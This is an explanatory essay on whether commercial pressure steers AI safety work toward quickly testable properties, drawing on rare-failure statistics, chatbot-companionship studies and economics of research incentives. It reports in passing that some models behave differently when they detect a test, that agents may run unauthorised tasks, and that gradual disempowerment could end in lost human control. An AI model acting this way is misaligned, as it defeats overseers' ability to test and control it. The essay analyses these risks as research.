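# Do commercial time horizons bias AI safety work toward quickly verifiable properties?

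## What is the claim, and which AI safety properties are slow to show results?

AI safety work is the research, testing and engineering that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work themselves, alongside their product releases and with money from customers and investors. They can find out some of what they need to know almost at once. To learn how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, a team sends it a list of such requests and counts the refusals. One public list, AdvBench, has 520 entries, and a team can run it in an afternoon. It takes much longer to learn how years of chatbot use affect a person. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters,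 over an average of twelve months. Their surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the paper appeared in September 2026, two years after the surveys began.

The time between doing a piece of safety work and getting evidence of whether it worked is its *feedback lag*. A refusal rate is a *quickly verifiable property*, meaning one that a company can test convincingly within days or weeks, before it releases a model. The effect of long use on people is a *slow-to-evidence risk*: only long use, very many trials or changes across society can show whether it is there. Critics of the industry suspect that pressure for fast returns draws companies toward quickly verifiable properties and away from slow-to-evidence risks. In that form the suspicion is hard to test, because it runs four claims together:

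1. AI companies have a short *commercial time horizon*. They, or their investors, look only a little way ahead when they judge whether spending pays.
2. Safety properties differ in feedback lag, and by a lot.
3. The safety work that companies do tilts toward properties with short lags.
4. The tilt is larger than society would choose.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. A company with impatient investors might show no tilt if a regulator made it pay for slow studies. Its tilt might also be harmless. A test that produces results within days lets engineers fix a model before the public uses it, and a sensible public planner would fund many such tests. The tilt is a *distortion* only to the extent that the mix of projects companies choose differs from the mix that would serve society best. Likewise, a company's short horizon is *short-termism* only when the company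 gives future returns less weight than society would. All four claims could also be true even if something other than the short horizon produced most of the tilt.

### Three answers

One answer is that the bias is real and does harm. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies have economic reasons not to study or publish anything that might hurt sales or lead to regulatory action. Companies also hold the records of how people use their products, so outsiders cannot easily do this research. Comparing papers from five companies and six American universities, they found that corporate research was concentrated on work done before a model's release. This supports the third claim better than the first, because the incentive they describe is to avoid damaging findings, whether those findings take a day or five years to produce.

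A critic could accept that AI safety work favors quickly verifiable properties but doubt that commercial time horizons are the cause. Researchers everywhere like problems on which they can measure progress, and quick tests are the kind the field knows how to build. Anyone who expects far more powerful AI within a few years also has a non-commercial reason to skip a ten-year study. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use made up only 6 percent of papers from universities, which have no chatbot to sell, and 4 percent of papers from companies. On this view, lengthening investors' horizons would change little.

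The third answer stresses the safety work that commerce pays for. Safety work can help a company keep its customers and avoid lawsuits, and the company has the computers and data to do it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness, which OpenAI staff conducted with the MIT Media Lab. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from a team led from Anthropic, presents a method for predicting failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Both projects suggest that these firms care about more than short-term measures such as weekly refusal rates. Still, the four-week trial, though long for AI testing, was short compared with a chatbot habit that may last for years.

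### What holds the evidence up

The weight each answer deserves depends partly on the second claim, about feedback lag. "Slow" covers several different obstacles, and more money removes only some of them.

| Safety property | What holds up the evidence | Would more money shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model refuses common dangerous requests | Very little; a few hundred prompts are enough | There is hardly a wait to shorten |
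| Whether a failure is rarer than one in a million uses | The number of trials | Yes, since trials can run side by side |
| What long use does to a person | Calendar time, and people who drop out | Only slightly; a bigger sample sharpens the answer without bringing it forward |
| What widespread use does to an economy or a state | Calendar time, and the lack of a second society for comparison | Hardly at all |
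| How a model that nobody has built yet will behave | The model does not exist | No, except by way of indirect evidence |

### Rare failures

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in *n* independent tests therefore puts the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate near 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Three hundred tests with no failures support a claim of less than one failure in a hundred. A claim of less than one in a million requires about three million tests with no failures, or roughly 4.7 million with one failure.

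Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to the *safety evaluations*, the tests for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, that companies publish with their models. For a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests, 299 prompts without a failure are enough at the usual 5 percent standard, so AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand, AdvBench provides almost no evidence. A model that fails once in two thousand requests is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails once in a thousand, so a pass should barely change a reader's opinion. Even 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate by a factor of two once the rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur went through eight test suites and found them adequate for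 common harms, contrary to the complaint that safety benchmarks are worthless, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, as Jones and colleagues point out. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million, which would be good for most products, means a thousand failures daily. That matters little if the failures are wrong dates, but even one response with working instructions for a poison may be too many.

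Engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program meets such a standard. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion about the program has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first watch a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief that the program is sound, and then the confidence comes from that belief rather than from the test.

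Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the testing had achieved. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Engineers find and remove large faults early, leaving many small ones that each take a long time to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the program needs a new failure-free record afterwards. The same problem applies to AI, where a company may retrain a model several times a year. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, and even a long record of harmless conversations with the older version would be only partial evidence that the newer one will be harmless.

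However, those 114,000 years are machine time, and a million copies of a program running in parallel get through a billion hours in about six weeks. Similarly, a company that answers billions of prompts can easily run three million more as a test. Evidence about rare failures is slow to gather because it takes many trials, but a company can buy more trials. Making sure the trials are good is harder. They must resemble real use and be independent of each other, which three million rewordings of one question are not. Something also has to judge the answers, and an automatic grader that raises one false alarm per ten thousand answers will raise 300 in three million, enough to make the failure the team is looking for hard to find.

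Several groups have tried to learn more from fewer trials. Jones and colleagues ask the model each question many times, estimate how likely each question is to draw out a bad answer, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. They extend that curve to forecast from 900 questions how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For misuse, 86 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method can forecast for up to a thousand times as many questions as were tested. A test of a thousand questions therefore extends to a million at most, which is under two minutes of traffic at a billion queries a day. The method also relies on the ten highest values in the sample and assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related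 problem, estimating the combined rate of all the kinds of failure that no test has yet found.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying old conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The resulting predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good. But the method cannot measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a test of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. For such cases, OpenAI relies on people and programs that deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Kaur shows why this can be worthwhile. If an attack works nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide about a one-in-a-thousand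 harm. But somebody has to have thought of the attack and know both success rates.

### Effects that build up in people

More hardware can't make harms that accumulate in a person appear sooner, and existing trials show that even a partial answer takes a long time. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for where each had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives may explain both the hours and the loneliness.

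The results for the conditions the researchers controlled were less consistent. In the March 2025 version, they credited voice chatbots with slightly lower loneliness and dependence than text chatbots, an advantage that faded with heavy use. In a different abstract of the same trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they reported detecting no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there is no baseline for judging the effects of chatbot use itself.

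*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", from warm and chummy to cold and formal, and randomly assigned each person one version. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at ending a conversation grew over the four weeks, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warmth made no detectable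 difference to emotional or social health.

A company can collect first-session ratings in a day, and Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train their models on preferences from single conversations. Medical researchers call this kind of measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. They use it in place of the *final outcome*, the result that people care about, because it is quicker to obtain. Tumour shrinkage, for example, may stand in for survival. Kaur says that a surrogate must predict the final outcome in the population concerned, and in medicine some well-regarded surrogates have turned out not to. Here the first-session rating overstated how engaging people would find the chatbot a few weeks later, and it did not predict their health.

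Longer studies exist, but their length creates other problems. Zhang and colleagues found that people who stayed intensely involved with Character.AI reported lower well-being a year later, and that spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The effects were small. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the opening survey answered the follow-up, and the heaviest users at the start were among the least likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could observe, but they could not correct for unobserved ones or tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the study.

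Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, also studied the question for twelve months, and their results depended on the measure used. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four rounds of the survey. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to report more isolation four months later on a single question. That effect did not appear on a broader measure of social connection, although people who felt less connected did go on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution, and after two year-long studies it is still unclear how much of the loneliness chatbots cause. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without, and keep them to it for a year or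 more.

A richer company could not simply recruit more people and finish sooner. Twelve thousand people for a month add up to as many hours of use as a thousand people for a year, but none of them reaches a twelfth month of use. Kirk and colleagues have some direct evidence on this. Alongside the main trial, they gave 1,506 other people one conversation and questioned them again a month later. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on this group's wish for AI companionship by then, but the wish had grown in people who talked with them daily. Recruiting people who already have years of use is quicker, but those people chose to become heavy users, which again makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

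Chatbots can change considerably during a long study. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. A five-year study started today would probably report on a kind of chatbot that people no longer used. This weakens the commercial case for slow research, since the results come too late to improve the product that prompted the study. The public case remains nearly as strong if later products share the harmful trait.

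### Effects across society

Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too. A survey of users could not detect this, because the friends may never have used the chatbot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures. These systems serve human interests tolerably well, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Firms and states that hold back are at a competitive disadvantage. Losing influence in one place also makes it harder for people to defend their influence elsewhere. For example, companies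 that have replaced their workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system ever revolts.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, evidence of disempowerment will emerge very slowly, and the early signs may look like good news. They describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which growth is strong, public services improve and people are well off, but people make a shrinking share of decisions. Every AI system might pass every test its maker sets, because each is doing what its user asked. They suggest several measures, such as AI's share of national income or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they concede that there is no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members, and no unaffected society to compare with.

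This argument is about mechanisms and has little measurement behind it so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Kasirzadeh on the question of mechanism. The point about feedback lag requires only that the scenario be possible. A company that wanted to rule it out before its next release would not know what test to run.

### Models that nobody has built yet

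Much AI safety research concerns future systems more capable than any that exist. Tests on present systems are evidence about future ones only if the two are similar, an assumption Littlewood and Strigini also examined. When engineers argue that a new product is safe because earlier ones were, the earlier record may be too short, or the new product may differ from the old ones in some respect that matters. Even without such a difference, a short record proves little. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last five models all proved safe, the next therefore has a one in seven chance of being unsafe. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes no important difference between the models. Software has no accepted measure of how similar two products are, and developers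 build a new AI model to do what the last one could not.

OpenAI's replay method has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It uses conversations people had with the older model, and a more capable successor may attract different requests. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. An oversight method may work well while people can check a model's answers, but nobody can observe how it performs on answers people can't check until a model produces some. Researchers can build a weaker imitation of that situation today, but they can't find out how closely it resembles the real one until the later model exists.

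### Slow evidence and distant harm

A harm can be well under way before anyone can demonstrate it, so properties that are slow to verify do not only concern long-term risks. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. If years of such use damage people, the damage has already begun, though the study that proves it may be years away. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. These are allegations, and lawsuits are a poor measure of how common a harm is, but the families were in court before any year-long study of the service had reported results.

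The opposite case, in which a test gives quick results about a harm that may be years away or may never happen, is just as common. For example, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give out instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, which could lead to a catastrophe.

The distinction affects what can be blamed on commercial time horizons. A company that doesn't discount the future at all can still neglect a risk that is slow to produce evidence, because it acts on the evidence it has. A company whose investors look only to the next quarter may spend freely on preventing a distant catastrophe if a test for it gives results within a week.

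## Why would a company seeking profit avoid research with a long wait?

A drug that reaches patients in three years does more good than the same drug in eighteen, because fewer people die before it arrives and more time remains before something better replaces it. Even a public planner would therefore favour quick projects, other things being equal. The profit motive distorts the choice only if waiting lowers a project's value to the company faster than it lowers the value to society. With drug companies in mind, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, identified two causes of this gap: short-termism, and patents that run out while the company is still testing.

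### The model

The company in the model has an invention, such as a new chemical compound, and must decide whether to spend *c* on bringing it to market. The attempt succeeds with probability *p* and takes *t* years, the *commercialization lag*. For a drug, most of that time is spent on clinical trials. A drug that sells at cost is worth *v* a year to society. While a patent keeps imitators away, the drug's maker earns a profit of π a year. The patent lasts *T* years, 20 in the United States, and its term starts at invention because a drug company that waited until after its trials to file would risk losing the patent to a rival or a leak. Once the patent expires, copies drive the maker's profit to zero.

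Society values a year's use of a product less the longer it has to wait, multiplying the value by the social discount factor δ for each year of waiting. Here δ = γ/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate and γ is the chance that a product escapes obsolescence in a given year. The company instead uses the private discount factor ηδ, where η is 1 for a company with no short-termism and lower for an impatient one. If δ = 0.95 and η = 0.9, then ηδ = 0.855, so the company demands a return of about 17 percent a year from projects on which society would accept about 5 percent.

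*Effective monopoly life* (EML) is the number of years of protected sales the company can expect, with each year discounted by ηδ. *Effective total life* (ETL) is the number of years of use society can expect, with each year discounted by δ.

EML = *p* · [(ηδ)ᵗ − (ηδ)ᵀ] / (1 − ηδ)

ETL = *p* · δᵗ / (1 − δ)

EML adds up the years from *t* until the patent expires, and it is zero if the lag outlasts the patent. ETL adds up all the years from *t* onward, since δ already allows for obsolescence. The company goes ahead if EML · π is at least as large as the cost *c*. Society would want it to go ahead whenever ETL · *v* is at least as large as *c*. Dividing EML by ETL gives the share of the invention's useful life from which the company expects to profit:

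EML/ETL = [(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ)] · (ηᵗ − ηᵀ · δᵀ⁻ᵗ)

The chance of success cancels out of the ratio. If η is 1 and the patent never expires, the ratio is 1 for every lag. A long wait still makes the project less attractive, but equally so for the company and for society, so there is no distortion. If the patent does expire but its term starts on the day of the first sale, the ratio is below 1 but still the same for every lag. The company then does too little research overall but doesn't favor quick projects.

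If the company has no short-termism, δ is 0.95 and the patent lasts 20 years, the ratio of private to social value is 0.58 for a three-year lag and 0.10 for an eighteen-year lag. The extra fifteen years reduce the invention's value to society by a little over half and its value to the company by 92 percent. If the patent never expires but the company is impatient, with η at 0.9, the ratio is 0.31 for a one-year lag and 0.15 for an eight-year lag. The extra seven years reduce the value to society by 30 percent and the value to the company by two-thirds.

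| Assumptions (δ = 0.95, success certain) | Lag in years | ETL | EML | EML/ETL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent of 20 years, η = 1 | 3 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.58 |
| Patent of 20 years, η = 1 | 18 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| No patent limit, η = 0.9 | 1 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| No patent limit, η = 0.9 | 8 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Patent of 20 years, η = 0.9 | 3 | 17.1 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| Patent of 20 years, η = 0.9 | 18 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

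The bottom two rows combine both causes, which reinforce each other. A longer lag uses up more of the patent's life, and an impatient company undervalues the years that remain.

This biases which projects companies choose, which is a separate problem from the familiar complaint that they do too little research. Budish and colleagues imagine a vaccine that men take at 20 to prevent prostate cancer, which tends to strike in their fifties or later. The vaccine would be very valuable, but its trial would outlast the patent. A drug that extends the life of a man with late-stage prostate cancer from six months to eight is much less valuable, but its trial is short. A company may well develop the drug and not the vaccine. Budish and colleagues then studied records of cancer trials, which fit this pattern.

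A project with a low ratio can still be worth funding. In the eighteen-year case with a patient company, EML is still nearly 0.8, so a drug that would earn $500 million a year justifies spending up to about $387 million. The lag increases the earnings needed to justify a project's cost, so only projects that would have been barely profitable without it drop out. Slow research can still be profitable if it is cheap or has an enormous payoff.

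### From drugs to AI safety

When the model is applied to AI safety, *t* is the time until a piece of safety work earns the company anything. Patents matter much less here than in medicine, but copying by rivals can have the same effect as a patent's expiry. If competitors can use a safety technique three years after the idea first appears, *T* is 3. For a patient company with δ at 0.95, the ratio is 0.13 for work that pays off in three months, 0.05 for work that takes two years, and zero for work that takes more than three years.

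The effect of a long wait depends on when the copying clock starts. Rivals who learn a technique by studying the finished product can begin only at its release, so the ratio is the same for every lag. Rivals who learn it from published papers or staff hired away can begin while the original developer is still testing. Safety researchers at AI companies publish a good deal of their work, so the drug case, where the clock starts at the idea, is probably the better guide.

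Obsolescence does not by itself bias companies against research with a long wait, even in AI, where a system may be out of date within a year. A product that nobody uses any more has no value to society either, so the model includes obsolescence in δ, which is the same for the company and society. Rapid obsolescence even weakens the effect of copying, because it leaves little value for imitators to take. With δ at 0.7 and a 20-year limit, a patient company's ratio is almost 1 for a three-year lag and still 0.51 for an eighteen-year lag.

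An exception arises when a finding outlives the product that prompted it, as the result of a five-year chatbot study might. Regulators, parents and other developers could use that result long after the chatbot's maker had lost interest. For such research, the company's γ is lower than society's. In the formula, this has the same effect as an η below 1, even if the company and its investors are perfectly patient.

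The ratio π/*v*, profit as a share of social value, also differs between projects. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies capture between 2 and 20 percent of the social value of their innovations. At the extreme, no company would pay for a large trial of whether a particular exercise routine prevents heart disease, since anyone could follow the advice for free. A study of how chatbots affect people over several years poses a similar problem, because every competitor can read it.

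A low π/*v* shifts research toward quick properties only if the ratio is lower for slow properties than for quick ones, which seems likely. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb embarrasses its maker the same day, but many of the losses from wide use fall on people who were never customers, such as the friends who lose company when someone turns to a chatbot. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a similar split among firms that use AI agents. Each firm loses output when its agents waste computing capacity on unauthorised tasks, so it has its own reason to pay for checks. But it treats the risk of an economy-wide loss as fixed, even though its own agents add to that risk. In Pinter's model, a small coordinated shift of spending from computing capacity to verification can leave people better off.

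### Why patient shareholders can own an impatient company

Budish and colleagues do not explain where a low η comes from. Short shareholdings, the usual explanation, are not enough to account for it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can gain from an investment without holding the stock until it pays off. If the market recognises a good ten-year project, the share price rises now, and a shareholder who plans to sell next month benefits.

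A company may avoid research with a long wait when investors cannot see the project. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled investors who judge a company's future partly by its latest earnings, and a manager who can raise those earnings by skipping an investment that would have paid off later. The investors are rational, so they expect managers to do this and discount reported earnings accordingly. But they would also discount the earnings of a manager who stopped, and the company's share price would suffer. Everyone would do better if managers invested properly and investors took earnings at face value, but then every manager would have a reason to inflate them.

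The effect is larger when the manager cares more about today's share price and when investors rely more on today's earnings to forecast later ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the proper rate of return is 10 percent, the manager will soon sell a tenth of their shares, and investors put a weight of one half on the latest earnings. Under Stein's equation, the manager then turns down hidden investments that return less than 83 percent. With a weight of one-twentieth, the cutoff falls to 28 percent. Stein uses this to explain why young biotechnology companies can lose money for years and still command high share prices. Their current earnings are a poor guide to their future, so managers have less reason to inflate them. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about not worrying about current earnings until they turn positive.

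All of this depends on the investment being hard for investors to see. They can easily see a new factory, and research budgets have their own line in the accounts. Stein's examples of hidden investment are better customer service and low prices to build market share. Slow safety work is partly visible. Investors may see a company's total research spending without knowing whether it went on a two-year study of users or on the next model. If the company delays a release for another month of tests, outsiders see only that the product is late.

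Stein offers one suggestive case. In 1980 Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms. The firms' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million. The accounting change had not made the underlying projects any worse. Yet Analog's in-house research, which had always counted against earnings, kept growing quickly over the same years, so the case is stronger evidence that the company moved its spending around than that it gave up on the long term.

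Hidden information can also lead companies to invest too much in long-term projects. Bebchuk and Stole (1993) agree that managers with short-term goals invest too little when investors cannot observe the amount. When investors can observe the amount but not how productive the investment is, these managers invest too much, because investors take a large budget as a sign that the managers have found something worth spending on. An AI company that announces the size of its long-term safety team could be tempted to do the same. The announcement may please investors or customers whatever the team achieves, so the company has more reason to make the team large than to make it effective.

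### Measured tasks and unmeasured ones

Stein's manager chooses between this year and later years. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a choice between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it cannot. A bias toward the measurable tasks can arise there without impatience. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to work harder, but also to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test leaves out, and more on the basic skills it covers.

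They prove an extreme version of this with the example of a building contractor. The contractor divides working time between finishing on schedule and taking care over the details, and the homeowner can measure only punctuality. Without any care, the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the homeowner can simply ask for a sensible mixture. But if the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, only the hours spent on the schedule earn extra money. The contractor then spends every hour on the schedule, and the homeowner gets a punctual, worthless job. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality and wants it.

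The result is less extreme if time spent on one task takes less away from the other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, a reward for test scores helps both. Likewise, a reward for passing quick AI tests would help with both if the work of passing them also made a model safer in ways that take longer to check.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives cases from business. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Holmström also thinks that pressure for measurable results in BP's exploration business probably contributed to its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry hardly any risk, and on most days nothing goes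 wrong. This is the slow-to-evidence problem in an older industry, since the saving is immediate while the harm is rare and comes much later. But the spill had several causes, and one disaster cannot show how much the incentives contributed.

An AI company faces this problem internally when it promotes researchers for results that it can count within a review period. Those results can be important, but the danger is in rewarding them too strongly. Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the multitasking idea to whole companies, which must divide their effort between growth and profit margins, and study how this choice interacts with what stock market investors are watching. The visible result that crowds out everything else could therefore be something other than earnings, such as an AI company's number of users or the date of its next launch.

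### Why only checkable safety earns a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner can at least offer a flat fee, but customers cannot pay an AI company a fixed wage. They pay for a product, and they can pay more for a safer one only if they can tell it is safer.

Suppose two companies sell otherwise equal chatbots, and one of them spends $50 million on making its chatbot less harmful to people who use it for years. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart pay the same for both, so the careful company is $50 million worse off. If it had spent the money on refusing dangerous requests, a corporate customer could have run a few hundred prompts in an afternoon, seen the difference and paid more for it. Buyers may care far more about the long-term harm, but they won't pay more for a chatbot that causes less of it unless they have some way of detecting the difference.

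Markets do reward some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency takes the blame, so agencies will pay for a safer model or train it further themselves. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may invest too little, because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the gain.

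But in Tsoy's model, the agencies know how much the provider has invested in safety when they negotiate the fee, and accidents become predictably rarer as the provider collects more training data. Without that knowledge, the fee could not depend on the investment, and the provider would not be rewarded for it. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors that training on more data reduces, and excludes catastrophic risks. Those limits fit the argument well, because the errors for which his market works are common enough for a customer to notice.

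Regulators have more power than customers, but they also need evidence. If a model must pass a test before release, the test has to end before release. A regulator could instead order a company to follow its users for five years, but somebody would then have to judge a study that finished long after the product had spread. Regulators currently have little information even about quick tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several early laws concentrate on transparency, no standardised outside audits of companies' safety frameworks exist, and policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. A regulator in that position can most easily reward a company for producing a document or a score.

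Concern for its reputation could in principle lead a company to invest in safety that nobody can check in advance, since companies that turn out to have harmed people lose customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises this possibility as a counter to the standard prediction that companies spend too little on preventing harm when the consequences come long after the action. It also notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The incentive works only if the public can trace the harm to the company, and it weakens the longer the harm takes to appear. With the discount factors used above, an impatient company would treat a $100 million loss in eight years as equivalent to a $29 million loss today, while society would count it as $66 million.

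The bias can be worse in AI than in medicine because an AI company can use a safeguard before proving that it works. A drug company can't sell until it has evidence, so patients and shareholders both have to wait. If an AI safeguard works, users benefit from the first day, but any reward for having a provably safer product comes only after the proof. Suppose the proof takes eight years. Even with no short-termism and no copying, the company's discounted reward covers only 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, of the safeguard's useful life, compared with 100 percent in the drug model. The company would therefore still prefer safeguards that it could prove quickly. This doesn't apply to a study that produces only knowledge, because society doesn't benefit from it until the results are in either.

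### Where the argument breaks down

A patient owner removes part of the bias. A founder with firm control, or a company with enough cash to avoid selling new shares, can set η close to 1. Stein regards this financial slack as protection against the pressure he describes. Paying executives in shares they cannot sell for years also reduces the bias. But patience does not prevent copying, keep benefits from going to outsiders, or help customers see what they are buying. The owner therefore still has to be willing to lose money on slow safety work, unless the work is cheap.

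Companies can also reduce the multitasking problem by how they divide up work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, and give strong incentives only for the easily measured ones. An AI company could keep a separate group on flat pay for research that takes years. Its members may not need bonuses if they care about the subject, as people who choose safety research often do. But whoever sets the group's budget still answers to the rest of the company.

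Budish and colleagues treat profit as fixed, but they acknowledge that quick projects should attract more entrants, which would lower the profit from each and weaken the bias. This crowding was too weak to cancel the bias in their cancer data, but AI safety could be different. If every major chatbot refuses nearly all common dangerous requests, another improvement in the refusal rate wins few customers, and a company might stand out by demonstrating a safety property that is harder to verify.

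The most direct way to make a company care about a slow harm is to make it expect a large liability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. If courts trace only half of all harms to the company responsible, and judgment comes eight years later, a company with η at 0.9 takes full account of the harm only if damages are about 4.6 times the loss. The company must also be able to pay those damages. One with assets of $10 billion loses no more from a $500 billion claim than from a $10 billion one, so the deterrent is weakest for the largest disasters.

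## Does drug development show that companies neglect slow research?

In 2011 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two trials of treatments for prostate cancer. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread, a stage at which about 20 percent of patients live at least five more years. Researchers followed the men for a median of 12.8 months and found that the drug added 3.9 months of life. The trial took three years, and Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for it. The other trial enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, about 80 percent of whom live at least five years. Because so few of these men died early, researchers had to follow them for a median of 9.1 years to show that the treatment prolonged life. That trial took 18 years, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for it.

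Budish and colleagues use this pair of trials to illustrate their model's prediction that companies tend to avoid projects with a long commercialization lag. Two trials don't prove this, and a wider test is difficult because research that nobody does leaves no record. An economist can't count the missing projects or look up how long they would have taken.

Researchers can use patients' survival rates to estimate the likely lag for cancer drugs, even those that no company has tried to develop. Doctors classify cancers by the organ where they start and how far they have spread, and each combination defines a group of patients for whom somebody could develop a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence that a cancer drug prolongs life, so trials take longer in groups that survive longer.

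### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Budish and colleagues combined two American registries. One records how long cancer patients lived, from 1973 to 2009. The other lists clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 and the types and stages of cancer each accepted. Matching the two gave 201 groups of patients. The average group was eligible for 945 trials, with a range of 221 to 7,385. Five-year survival rates ranged from below 1 percent to 94 percent.

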